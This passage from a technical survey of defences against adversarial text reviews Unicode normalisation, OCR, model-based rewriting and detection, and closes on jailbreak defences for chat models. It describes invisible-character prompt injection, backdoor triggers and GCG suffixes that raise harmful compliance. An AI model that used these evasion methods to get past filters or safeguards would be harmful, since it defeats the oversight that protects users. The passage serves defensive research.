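Criminals used the first class before researchers studied it. *Fall of Giants* (2021) lists 24 suitable zero-width characters and reports that a phishing campaign in 2018 put such characters inside malicious links to get past Microsoft's email filters. Deletion is harder to use in practice because most programs do not copy deleted characters, so the attacker has to send the raw text directly to the model.

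Boucher and colleagues found that one hidden edit could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and that three broke most models. Their attack needs only query access and uses a genetic search, like the earlier one for synonyms, with 32 candidate sets of edits and up to ten rounds. In one test, a model had to decide whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With five edits, the attacker made the model give a chosen answer up to 80.0% of the time when the model's scores were visible and up to 79.6% when only its answer was visible. About a third of these attempts would have succeeded without any edits, since one of the three answers is correct.

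Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, including IBM's classifier for abusive comments. Boucher suggests that these models' tokenizers may discard such characters.

Hidden edits can also slow a model down. Invisible characters lengthen the input, and some look-alikes take longer to process than the letters they replace. When Boucher searched for the slowest inputs instead of the most damaging ones, a translation model took at least twice as long, and reordering caused the longest delays. The attack raises c_f in the cost formula, so a rule that removes these characters first may save more computation than it uses.

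### Normal forms and look-alike tables

Some characters can be stored in more than one way in Unicode. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines standard versions, called normal forms, so that programs can compare equivalent texts. Two of these forms are common in preprocessing.

NFC merges versions of a character that should always look the same. "Ç" can be a single code point or a plain "C" followed by a combining cedilla, a mark that attaches to the letter before it. NFC converts both to the single code point. It breaks each character into its parts, puts any marks in a fixed order and recombines them. Most text is already in this form, so a quick check is usually enough.

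NFKC also merges characters that look different but have the same underlying identity. It replaces the ligature "ﬁ", which is one code point, with the separate letters "f" and "i". It also turns the decorative bold and script alphabets that people use as fonts on social media into plain letters. But it removes some distinctions that matter, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

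Both forms leave a Cyrillic "а" unchanged because it is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin "a". They also leave zero-width characters, direction controls and backspaces in the text. To catch the Cyrillic letter, a defender needs a table of characters that look alike.

The Unicode Consortium publishes such a table, called confusables.txt. The developer paultendo counted about 6,565 entries in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Only 605 of them map a character to a Latin letter or digit and cover a case that NFKC does not already handle. The table and NFKC also map 31 characters differently. One is "ſ", the long "s" of old printed books, which the table maps to "f" because of its shape and NFKC maps to "s" because of its meaning. If the table is applied first, "teſt" becomes "teft", and if NFKC is applied first, it becomes "test".

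A bigger problem is that the Consortium designed the table to detect names that imitate other names, not to rewrite text. It maps a capital "I" to a lowercase "l" because the two look alike in many fonts. This is harmless when a program only compares usernames, but as a preprocessing step it would turn "I disagree" into "l disagree". A defender therefore has to limit the table to characters that should not appear in the model's expected input.

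### A rule for each kind of edit

Boucher recommends separate rules for the four classes. The system can delete a standard set of invisible characters. For deletions, it can carry out each backspace before the model reads the text. For reordering, it can run the algorithm that screens use to lay out mixed left-to-right and right-to-left text, then store the characters in the displayed order.

Look-alike characters are the hardest to handle because Unicode is so large. Besides using a table, a system can look for words that mix alphabets, since people often mix languages within a sentence but rarely within a word. Dropping such a word would let an attacker delete any word by changing one letter, much as attackers could blank out words under Robust Encodings. Boucher prefers that the system stop and raise an alarm or, where that is impractical, convert the odd letters to the word's main alphabet.

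This check can miss a word made entirely of look-alikes. For example, "ѕсоре" looks like the English "scope", but all five letters are Cyrillic. The check also doesn't catch look-alikes within one alphabet. In 2000, fraudsters collected passwords at "paypaI.com", which had a capital "I" in place of the "l".

These rules need no model. Each can process the text in one or a few passes, and the target model then runs once, so c_T is close to zero and N is 1. The operator's main burden is writing and maintaining the rules.

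### Reading the text as an image

A more general defence is to give the model only what a reader would see. The system draws the text as an image, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR) and passes the resulting text to the target model. The operator does not have to list every harmful character or retrain the model.

Boucher reports a test of this defence on an English-to-French translation model, using 500 adversarial examples for each class of edit. It stopped all of the invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks and mitigated most of the look-alike attacks. On ordinary text, the OCR program sometimes misread undamaged letters, which lowered the BLEU score (a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one) by 6.2%.

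This test is less demanding than it sounds because the attacks were static. The system also resolved control characters in software before it drew the text, and that simple rule probably explains much of its success in stopping the deletions. Look-alike characters remained a problem because OCR misreads them more often than ordinary letters.

OCR also takes far more computation than rules do, because the system has to run an image-recognition model as well as the target model. It must also fit text of any length onto fixed-size images (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023, *When Vision Fails*). Shrinking a long text would make it illegible, so the system has to divide it across several images, read each one separately and join the results. If each image holds one line, a 50-line document needs 50 runs of the recognition model before the target model can start. Splitting a word between images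 also makes it harder to recognise, and the edges of the images can add false spaces.

### Accent marks that mislead the reader

*When Vision Fails* shows that an attacker can control the image as well. The attack adds combining accent marks, which Unicode allows on almost any letter, so the text looks slightly untidy but remains readable. It uses the same kind of search as *Bad Characters* but, unlike the attack in that paper, it is adaptive.

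The table gives the results with zero and with five added marks. The chrF score compares short letter sequences in a translation with those in a reference translation, and F1 measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one.

| System | Measure | No added marks | Five added marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-French translation behind OCR | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| Classifier for abusive comments behind OCR | Accuracy | 87.6% | 31.8% |
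| German-to-English translation directly from images | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question answering directly from code points | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

Two marks were enough to bring the abuse classifier below the 50% expected from guessing. With five marks in a sentence, the output of the OCR model, Microsoft's TrOCR, differed from the input by 12 single-character edits on average. Leaving out the marks would account for only five, so the model must have misread some letters as well.

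People had much less trouble than the defended classifier. Boucher and colleagues showed 194 people twelve short comments with added marks and asked which were abusive. The classifier had mislabelled six of them, but at least 93.8% of people judged each of those six correctly. People's accuracy fell below 90% on only one comment, "this band sucks anyways". Respondents may have read it easily but disagreed about whether it was abusive.

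The paper proposes another rule that deletes every code point from U+0300 to U+036F before drawing the text. Boucher and colleagues say that this fully mitigates the attack, and it removes every mark used in their experiments. But the range holds only 112 of the 256 combining marks that they count in Unicode. The rule also leaves "é" unchanged when it is typed as a single code point. A stricter version would first split accented letters into their parts and then delete marks from all the relevant ranges.

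OCR adds much less once an operator has such rules, because they already cover three of the four original classes. It then mainly catches look-alikes missing from the table. For most systems, that benefit seems too small to justify running an extra model and measurably reducing quality on ordinary text.

### The Adversarial Text Normalizer

Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, make the case for relying on rules alone. Their system, the Adversarial Text Normalizer, uses only string operations. It replaces look-alikes and decorative letters from a table, removes invisible characters and restores censored spellings of a fixed list of offensive words. It also repairs words broken up by punctuation:

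1. It splits the text at spaces.
2. In each piece, it counts the punctuation marks, ignoring those at the beginning and end.
3. It leaves the piece alone if the count is below a threshold or the piece looks like a web address.
4. Otherwise, it replaces the extra marks with spaces and joins neighbouring single letters back together.

Bitton and colleagues tested it on five versions of a hate-speech classifier, which earlier researchers had trained on examples people wrote to fool it. The table shows average scores across the five.

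| Attack | Score after the attack | Score with the normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Zero-width characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Added punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Added spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Typing errors | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Keyboard look-alikes ("@" for "a") | 53.9 | 54.2 |

The normaliser almost completely reversed the first three attacks and did not lower the score on ordinary text. It helped much less when the attacker added punctuation and spaces, because it could not always separate them from the original ones. It had no effect on typing errors, which need a spelling corrector.

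Adversarial training could not replace the normaliser. On a second test set, zero-width characters reduced the score of the version with the most varied training from 49.5 to 0.6, and the normaliser restored it to 49.5. The damage these characters do depends heavily on the model. In a test on pairs of sentences, they lowered RoBERTa's score from 62.1 to 35.5 but left BERT's at 53.8, which fits Boucher's suggestion that some tokenizers discard them.

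The normaliser processes about 77 texts per second on a server processor, or one every 13 milliseconds. With the times assumed earlier, that adds 65% to the computation for a small classifier but less than 1% for a chat model. Thirteen milliseconds is slow for string operations, so a faster implementation might reduce it considerably. Bitton and colleagues left out rules that require understanding words because they would take too much computation.

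Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to attack the system, first using their general knowledge and then with access to its code. On the resulting 98 texts, the classifiers averaged 39.5% without the normaliser and 41.3% with it, a gain of fewer than two texts. This result is evidence against the paper's conclusion that the normaliser offers sufficient protection even against adaptive attackers. Many of the specialists used misspellings and keyboard look-alikes, which the normaliser does not cover.

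### Cleaning the training text as well

Cleaning the training text in the same way as later input was a mistake for the detector of machine-written text described earlier. Its training data included RAID, a collection that contains each article in its original form and in twelve attacked versions. Cleaning exactly reversed three of the attacks, which turned those versions into copies of the original, and the usual removal of duplicates then deleted them. This reduced a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%.

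*DeBERTa-ConPara* compares all four combinations. The figures are the share of machine-written texts the detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones.

| Training text | Uncleaned input | Cleaned input |
|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Cleaned | 79.5% | 94.5% |

The detector trained on cleaned text caught only 11.1% of texts with look-alike characters and 1.1% of those with zero-width spaces when its input was not cleaned. Training on uncleaned text raised these figures to 85.8% and 73.8%, and cleaning the input as well raised both to 97.0%, the same as for unattacked text.

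There is a strong case for cleaning the input. If the operator will always do so, there is less reason to leave the training text uncleaned, because the difference is then only two points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of one version with different random seeds varied by as much as 10.7 points. Uncleaned training text is still useful in case the cleaning rules miss a character.

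Cleaning the input helped against only two of the twelve attacks and made no difference to paraphrases. It barely changed the detector's results on two other English collections that contained no unusual characters, so a system that handles only ordinary English loses almost no accuracy by using it.

### Damage to legitimate text

The same rules can damage text in other languages. *DeBERTa-ConPara* includes a cleaning step that deletes all accents and invisible formatting characters. French "pêcher" (to fish) and "pécher" (to sin) both become "pecher". Deleting the invisible characters also splits emoji built with joiners into their components, so the face with spiral eyes becomes a face followed by a dizzy symbol.

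In some scripts, zero-width joiners and non-joiners can change how letters connect and what a word means. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives a Persian example that means "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without it. Removing the non-joiner from the Malayalam word for "eyewitness" misspells it, and removing the joiner from "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala makes the first word look wrong.

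Look-alike rules can also create the mixed-alphabet words they are meant to remove. If a table replaces every Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a", the Russian word "мама" becomes a mixture of Cyrillic and Latin letters. A model trained on Russian may then have as much trouble with it as an English model has with a Cyrillic letter in "paypal". Rules against mixed words also affect some genuine names, such as the program μTorrent, which begins with a Greek letter. Converting that letter changes the name, and treating it as a sign of an attack would block a harmless message.

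### What to strip

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether chat models obey instructions written in invisible characters. One method used Unicode's Tags block, which contains invisible counterparts to ordinary letters. The other wrote each character in binary, with one zero-width character for 0 and another for 1, so the 12-character message "Reply VIOLET" took 96 characters. The most susceptible models obeyed 98–100% of the time when they could run code and the prompt explained the encoding. Without any explanation, no model obeyed more than 11% of the time.

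Graves recommends stripping the Tags block and suspicious sequences of zero-width characters, but not every zero-width character, because Indic scripts and emoji need joiners. Stripping the Tags block does little harm because it has few common uses. Among them are the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which would each turn into a plain black flag.

A run of 96 zero-width characters is easy to spot, but an attacker could spread them out by putting one after each visible letter. The context rules in *Unicode Security Mechanisms* suggest a better test of which characters are suspicious. They allow a zero-width non-joiner only where it separates letters that would otherwise connect, and a zero-width joiner only within certain letter clusters of Indic scripts. Neither case occurs between two Latin letters, so a filter could delete both characters there and keep them in Persian or Sinhala.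 The Unicode Consortium wrote these rules for identifiers such as usernames and web addresses, so a filter for running text would need an exception for emoji and testing on each language it serves. A later section covers a 2026 experiment with a document sanitiser.

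## Rewriting the whole text with another model, from 2022

Unicode rules reverse only the edits that someone has listed. A more general defence uses a second model to rewrite the whole text, to try to keep the meaning and remove whatever the attacker planted. Researchers call this purification, a term from image recognition, where a defender adds random noise to a picture and a generative model reconstructs a clean one. A rewriter can respond to many kinds of edit, often without changes to the target model. However, it may need far more computation than the model it protects, and it can change the meaning of ordinary text.

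*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an ideal purifier as one that weighs two probabilities:

P(original | input) ∝ P(original) × P(input | original)

The first factor on the right is how likely anyone is to write a given text. The second is how likely that text is to turn into the damaged input. BERT-Defense multiplied similar probabilities for each word. In the earlier phrase about a sweet and playful romantic comedy, PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent". "Smart" is much more common in such phrases, so a purifier would probably restore it. But it would make the same change if a reviewer had meant "impertinent".

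### Mask and refill

Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, adapted purification to text, with masks in place of noise:

1. The system makes ten copies of the input. In each copy, it masks some words at random and inserts extra masks between words.
2. BERT fills all the masks.
3. The classifier scores each completed copy, and the system averages the scores.

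Gietz and Kalita later built MaskPure on the same idea. The table gives BERT's accuracy with and without the defence. The attackers sent their queries through the defence and chose from either a short or a long list of candidates for each word.

| Attack | Film reviews, BERT alone | Film reviews, purified | News, BERT alone | News, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 90.6% |
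| TextFooler, 12 candidates | 20.4% | 81.5% | 32.8% | 61.5% |
| TextFooler, 50 candidates | 2.8% | 51.0% | 19.4% | 34.9% |
| BERT-Attack, 12 candidates | 18.5% | 76.7% | 34.3% | 49.7% |
| BERT-Attack, 48 candidates | 3.2% | 44.5% | 14.1% | 22.5% |

The defence works well on long reviews when the attacker has few candidates, but poorly on short news items when the attacker has many. Li, Song and Qiu argue that long candidate lists damage the meaning of the text, which fits Chiang and Lee's findings.

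Some of the gain comes from adversarial training rather than preprocessing. The main results used a single model, adversarially trained both to fill the masks and to classify the text. In a smaller test on 100 film reviews, an unmodified BERT filled the masks for a separate classifier. Accuracy under TextFooler with 12 candidates was 72%, compared with 86% for the specially trained model and 10% with no defence. With one copy instead of ten, the unmodified version reached only 20%. Using more than ten copies did not improve accuracy further, possibly because averaging gives the attacker a smoother signal, as Moon and colleagues also found.

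The refilled texts do not restore the original wording. One review contained the phrase "common logical sense to know that oil can not last forever", which became "general sense notion to knows that oils production can not last" after an attack and a refill. The classifier still gave the right label, with 80.4% confidence. As with random substitution, the defence works mainly by disrupting the attacker's choice of words, so a system that needs readable text afterwards could not use it.

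### Back-translation

Translating a text into another language and back produces much more natural sentences. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) give the example of a "gorgeous, high-spirited musical from India", which came back as a "beautiful, spirited musical from India". Masking and refilling words in the same sentence changed "India" to "China".

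Back-translation and random synonym substitution were compared on the film-review sentences of SST-2, under both static and adaptive attacks. SCPN is a sentence-level attack that paraphrases the text into a different grammatical form.

| Attack | No defence | Back-translation, static | Back-translation, adaptive | Random synonyms, static | Random synonyms, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 19.8% | 72.1% | 58.0% | 68.5% | 63.6% |
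| TextFooler | 36.2% | 76.6% | 36.0% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 11.8% | 54.1% | 8.5% | 35.2% | 68.5% |
| SCPN | 71.8% | 81.9% | 72.8% | 81.8% | 80.8% |
| Average | 34.9% | 71.2% | 43.8% | 61.3% | 71.9% |

Back-translation was the best of four methods in the static test but the worst in the adaptive test, where it gave no protection against the two word-level attacks. It still gave some protection against DeepWordBug, which edits letters, but most of that may have come from the spelling checker that every method in this experiment ran first.

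Wang and colleagues say the defence fails because the translator is itself a neural network, which an attacker can mislead. I suspect the lack of randomness also matters. A translator normally returns the same output for the same input, so the attacker can tell exactly which edits help, whereas substituting random synonyms changes the scores between queries.

### Training a rewriter on attacks

Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a rewriter specifically to undo attacks. Their system, ATINTER, uses T5, a language model that reads one text and writes another. The TextFooler attack changes a sentence one word at a time, so ATINTER trains on every intermediate version as well as the final one, with the original sentence as the correct output. It also trains on unaltered sentences, which it has to copy exactly, and this should limit the damage to ordinary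 text.

The test used five attacks, with no limit on queries, against BERT classifiers on four datasets. The clean column gives accuracy, and the other columns give the share of attacks that failed, first without ATINTER and then with it.

| Data | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 → 92.0 | 4.8 → 24.0 | 31.3 → 40.5 | 33.9 → 34.2 | 13.4 → 22.9 | 18.6 → 25.3 |
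| Other film reviews | 84.2 → 84.3 | 10.7 → 21.1 | 37.3 → 45.7 | 38.4 → 38.6 | 18.7 → 26.4 | 22.3 → 32.5 |
| Sentence pairs | 83.5 → 83.0 | 1.1 → 16.1 | 4.2 → 9.7 | 19.3 → 20.4 | 2.4 → 10.9 | 4.2 → 9.5 |
| News topics | 94.9 → 94.7 | 18.2 → 73.0 | 47.7 → 63.9 | 84.8 → 87.3 | 43.2 → 63.9 | 38.9 → 49.7 |

ATINTER barely affects clean accuracy. It is a strong defence against TextFooler on news topics, but three-quarters of the attacks still succeed on film-review sentences. ATINTER helps least against BAE, which uses BERT to choose replacement words. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these replacements differ too much from the ones ATINTER learnt to reverse.

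A rewriter can also protect classifiers it was not trained with. The rewriter trained on SST-2 with BERT raised the share of failed TextFooler attacks on RoBERTa from 5.0% to 25.1%. On news topics, it raised the share from 18.2% to 30.8%, well below the 73.0% reached by the rewriter trained on news. On sentence pairs, it raised the share only from 1.1% to 2.8%. An operator with an unusual task would therefore need to attack a classifier for that task, collect the results and train a new rewriter.

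Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could attack ATINTER itself, but they expect this to be difficult because the attacker never sees the rewriter's scores. The back-translation results make this less reassuring, since the attackers in those tests did not see the translator's scores either.

### Prompting a large model

A chat model can rewrite text without special training. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite texts that TextFooler had altered, then classified the rewrites with BERT. With the longer candidate list, BERT's accuracy was 73.52% on film reviews and 81.3% on news items, compared with 51.0% and 34.9% for mask-and-refill.

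These figures are weak evidence of how well a deployed defence would work, because the prompt included the correct label, which a deployed system relies on the classifier to predict. The prompt also gave GPT-3.5 the classifier's wrong label and asked for a sentence with the same meaning that the classifier would label correctly.

Moraffah and colleagues tried two simpler prompts on the news items. One left out the instruction about reaching the correct label and scored 78%. They take this as evidence that the method works when the label is unknown, but this is hard to judge because they describe the prompt as dropping an instruction rather than the label, so it may still have contained the label. The other prompt asked only for a paraphrase, as a real system could, and scored 52.7%. Undefended BERT scored 19.4%, so a plain paraphrase helps, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

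The comparison with earlier defences is also uneven, because GPT-3.5 rewrote finished attacks, whereas the mask-and-refill figures come from attackers who queried the whole system, including the defence. Back-translation scored 27 points lower on average in the second kind of test than in the first. The paper reports the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary text, but not after GPT-3.5 has rewritten it.

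*Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) repeats the idea with a stronger model, GPT-4o, which paraphrases, summarises or back-translates the input. It tests this defence against eight attacks, including TextFooler and several backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. Accuracy on unattacked inputs rose from 91.7% to 92.06%. The paper also trains GPT-2, a far smaller model, to imitate GPT-4o's rewriting, and reports comparable performance.

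### What rewriting costs

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A BERT-sized classifier with 110 million parameters that reads 200 tokens therefore uses

2 × 110 million × 200 = 4.4 × 10¹⁰ operations.

A rewriter with 8 billion parameters has to read 200 tokens and write about as many, which takes

2 × 8 billion × 400 = 6.4 × 10¹² operations,

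or about 145 times as much. The table applies the same estimate to other rewriters and includes the classifier's own work. T5 uses roughly half of its parameters to read and the other half to write. The GPT-2 row assumes the smallest version, with 124 million parameters.

| System | Operations for each text | Relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| ATINTER, 220 million parameters | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 3 times |
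| GPT-2 as rewriter | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 3.3 times |
| Mask and refill, ten copies | 8.8 × 10¹¹ | 20 times |
| ATINTER, 3 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10¹² | 28 times |
| Rewriter with 8 billion parameters | 6.4 × 10¹² | 146 times |

A prompt with 200 tokens of instructions would raise the last figure to about 219, unless the operator processes the instructions once and stores the result. For an 8-billion-parameter chat model that reads and writes 200 tokens, the same rewriter only doubles the computation.

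Larger rewriters protect better. Gupta and colleagues tested four sizes on SST-2 and measured the share of attack attempts that failed, averaged over all five attack methods. Without a defence, the average was 20.4%. It was 21.9% with a rewriter of 60 million parameters, 29.4% with 220 million, 37.8% with 770 million and 45.9% with 3 billion. The smallest rewriter barely helped, and even the largest stopped fewer than half of the attacks. Each further gain of about 8 points required three to four times as many parameters.

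Delay grows too, because a model can read all the tokens of an input at once but usually writes its output one token at a time. In the same paper, ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier. A large rewriter that writes 100 tokens a second would delay the classifier by two seconds on a 200-token text.

### Rewriting only suspicious texts

Most inputs are harmless, so an operator can save computation by running a detector first and rewriting only what it flags. *ZDDR* (Chen, He and Wu, 2024) does this without training on known attacks. Its detector looks for awkward writing by combining the probability that a language model assigns to the text with a large model's rating of its grammar. A large model then rephrases the flagged texts. Shaw and colleagues describe ZDDR as a combination that includes adversarial training, although its main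 claimed advantage is that it needs no prior knowledge of attacks. Chen and colleagues report that detection was 9% better than with existing techniques, measured by how well the scores separate attacked texts from ordinary ones, and that classification improved by 45% compared with the attacked inputs.

The saving can be large. Suppose that 1% of inputs are attacks, and that a BERT-sized detector flags 90% of them along with 5% of ordinary texts. It then flags 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85% of all inputs. With the 8-billion-parameter rewriter, the average cost in units of one classifier call is

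1 (detector) + 1 (classifier) + 0.0585 × 145 = 10.5

instead of 146. About 85% of the rewriting would still go to harmless texts. An attacker could also send a stream of suspicious-looking messages and push the cost back up to 147.

An attack that the detector misses reaches the classifier unchanged. If the rewriter restores the right answer for 80% of successful attacks and the detector misses 10% of them, the system gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% right instead of 80%. An attacker who tries to avoid the detector can do much more damage, as the universal defence framework of Wang and colleagues shows. The framework uses a BERT-based detector and replaces words in flagged texts with random synonyms. On SST-2, the detector caught 89.6% of TextFooler's texts, and its precision and recall across seven attacks imply that it also flagged between about 1% and 9% of ordinary texts.

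When attackers ignored the detector, the framework raised accuracy under TextFooler from 36.2% to 72.3% on SST-2 and from 12.4% to 89.2% on long film reviews. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points on both. In a separate experiment on BERT without the framework, Wang and colleagues made the attackers discard any text that the detector would flag. TextFooler's success rate fell from 60.9% to 35.9% on SST-2 and from 86.6% to 41.9% on long reviews.

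They read this as evidence that language models are more robust than earlier attacks implied. The result also shows a weakness in the framework, because a text that passes the detector is not repaired. Judging by the accuracy figures, TextFooler succeeded against the framework on only about 3% of long reviews when it ignored the detector. An attacker who took the detector into account could expect to succeed on closer to 42%, unless the framework's retrained classifier resisted better than ordinary BERT.

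Detection can also take longer than the repair. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) detects attacks by measuring how strongly each word influences the classifier, as RSMI does. It computes this influence in four ways and feeds the results to small trained networks. It then replaces the influential words in flagged texts with common synonyms. An ordinary BERT call took 20–30 milliseconds and the complete system took 80–90, including about 60 for the detector. Flagging texts saves little time in a system like this, because the repair is only a few lookups and another call to the classifier.

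### Sentence-level attacks

TextShield defends against word substitution, but Shen and colleagues also tested its detector on the Visual attack, which swaps letters for look-alikes, and on PAWS and T3, which work on whole sentences. The table gives the share of attacked texts that the detector caught.

| Attack | News | Film reviews | Business reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four word-level attacks | 90.4–96.6% | 90.8–98.0% | 90.0–98.3% |
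| Visual (characters) | 83.8% | 85.3% | 85.0% |
| PAWS (sentences) | 80.5% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| T3 (sentences) | 76.8% | 80.3% | 81.7% |

The detector missed about a fifth of the sentence-level attacks, at least twice its miss rate for any word-level attack. This test measured only detection. Even when the detector catches a rephrased sentence, TextShield can only swap individual words, which leaves the new sentence structure in place.

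Some sentence-level attacks are easy to detect because the text they produce is badly written. One SCPN attack turned a statement that viewers need not know about music into a question beginning "Why don't you know about music". The detector from Wang and colleagues, which was trained on SCPN, caught 98.3% of SCPN's texts on SST-2 and 86.7% from another sentence-level attack that it had not been trained on. A skilful paraphrase is already fluent, so a rewriter that looks for odd wording finds nothing to change. Attackers can also use large models. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses several language models together to alter texts so that they keep their meaning but mislead a chat model acting as a classifier.

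An added sentence causes a different problem, because a faithful rewriter keeps it. Suppose a passage says that the Marlow bridge opened in 1931, and an attacker adds that the Harlow bridge opened in 1958. The rewritten passage still contains both statements, so a system asked when the Marlow bridge opened may answer 1958. A summariser might drop one statement, but without the question it has no basis for choosing which one to keep.

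Paraphrasing also works better against backdoors triggered by form than against those triggered by content. *Reformulation is All You Need* reports much better results than three other defences against two backdoors, one triggered by a sentence structure and the other by a writing style, both of which a paraphrase naturally changes. But in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an attack triggered by an emoji still succeeded 94.92% of the time after paraphrasing, presumably because the rewriter kept the emoji as part of the message.

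### Changes to ordinary text

Paraphrasing also did much more harm in that 2026 experiment than in the tests on classifiers. The target was a model that writes answers to questions, and its share of acceptable answers fell from 82.81% to 66.41%, whereas clean accuracy rose slightly in the GPT-4o experiment. Rewording a text usually leaves its topic or sentiment label unchanged, but the answer to a question can depend on a single name or condition.

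Label accuracy can therefore hide serious changes of meaning. One news item in the GPT-3.5 experiment reported that consumer prices had dropped as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. After the attack and the rewrite, it said that prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs", which is nearly the opposite. The classifier labelled it "business" with 99.9% confidence, so it counted as a success. In another item, GPT-3.5 copied the attacker's phrase "hoax battalion leiter" into an otherwise fluent sentence.

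Sentiment is more exposed, because the rewriter may treat the word that decides the sentiment as the attack. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses a large model to clean the text and explain each change. In one of its examples of a successful defence, the model identified "hate" as a substitution meant to reverse the sentiment. But an unhappy customer could have written the same sentence, and it is often impossible to tell from the text alone whether an attacker changed it. The paper reports that cleaned texts stayed very similar to the originals, but a similarity score can remain high even when changing one word reverses the meaning.

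*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes a related effect in its own purifier, DiffTextPure, which randomly damages the words of a prompt and then reconstructs them. Harmful requests are rare in the purifier's training text, so it may reconstruct one as a more innocent request. This is useful when the purified prompt goes to a chat model that should refuse the original, but if it goes to a threat classifier, the purifier could erase the threat that the classifier is meant to detect.

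## Filtering and altering prompts to chat models, from 2023

Chat models write open-ended text instead of predicting a label, so a defence is meant to stop prompts from getting answers that the model should refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Researchers call these prompts jailbreaks.

Attackers have more freedom against chat models than in the experiments on classifiers. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people don't check a chat model's input, so an attack can look as strange as the attacker likes and be almost any length. They tested several defences against GCG, a program that searches for about 20 nonsense tokens to add to the end of a harmful request. Adding this suffix raised the share of harmful requests that the chat model Vicuna complied with from about 5% to 79%.

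Adversarial training was impractical because finding a single suffix can take hours. Jain and colleagues instead trained a model on harmful prompts written by people, but 95–96% of the GCG attacks still succeeded.

### Perplexity, paraphrasing and retokenisation

A perplexity filter rejects prompts that are very unlikely according to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

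where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose that nonsense tokens have a probability of 1/20,000. Adding 20 of them to a fluent prompt of 180 tokens raises its perplexity only from 20 to 40, because the formula averages over the whole prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a version that checks ten tokens at a time and rejects the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold.

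In the paraphrasing defence, GPT-3.5 reworded each prompt before the target model read it. Retokenisation keeps the wording but splits some words into smaller tokens, so "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". A tokeniser normally builds longer tokens by merging short ones, and this defence skips a random 40% of the merges.

The table shows how often two models complied with harmful requests. The win rate is the share of answers that a judge prefers to those of an older model.

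| Prompt and defence | Vicuna | Guanaco | Effect on ordinary prompts (Vicuna, Guanaco) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix, no defence | 5% | 31% | None |
| Suffix, no defence | 79% | 96% | None |
| Suffix, perplexity filter | 0% | 0% | Rejects 11.1% and 5.7% |
| Suffix, paraphrasing | 5% | 33% | Answer quality falls by about 10% and 15% |
| Suffix, retokenisation | 52% | 52% | Win rate falls by 6.8 and 4.3 points |

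The filter caught every suffix on these two models, but across five models it also rejected an average of 6.3% of ordinary prompts, and the version that checks short stretches rejected 8.9%. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts carried a nonsense suffix, the first version would reject all 100, along with about 620 ordinary prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of six defences for chat models, describes another version that reduces such false alarms by using a small classifier whose inputs also include the prompt's length.

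Jain and colleagues suggest applying another defence to flagged prompts instead of rejecting them, much as ZDDR rewrites only suspicious texts. If paraphrasing lowers answer quality by 10% but is applied to only 6.3% of ordinary prompts, the average loss across ordinary prompts is about 0.6%.

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect but left the harmful request in place, so it helps little if the model would have answered that request without the suffix. A third model, Alpaca, complied with 95% of plain harmful requests and with 88% of those that carried the suffix and were then paraphrased. Most of that small improvement came from GPT-3.5 refusing to paraphrase some requests. GPT-3.5 also sometimes answered an ordinary prompt instead of rewording it, and Vicuna, given the answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information.

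Retokenisation needs no extra model call, but it lengthens the input. It was the weakest of the three defences, and on another model, Falcon, it raised the attack success rate from 70% to 78%. It also made Vicuna answer more plain harmful requests, 11% instead of 6%. Jain and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse normally tokenised requests and refuse less reliably when the tokens change.

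### SmoothLLM

Nonsense suffixes tend to stop working when a few of their characters change. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, built a defence on this weakness:

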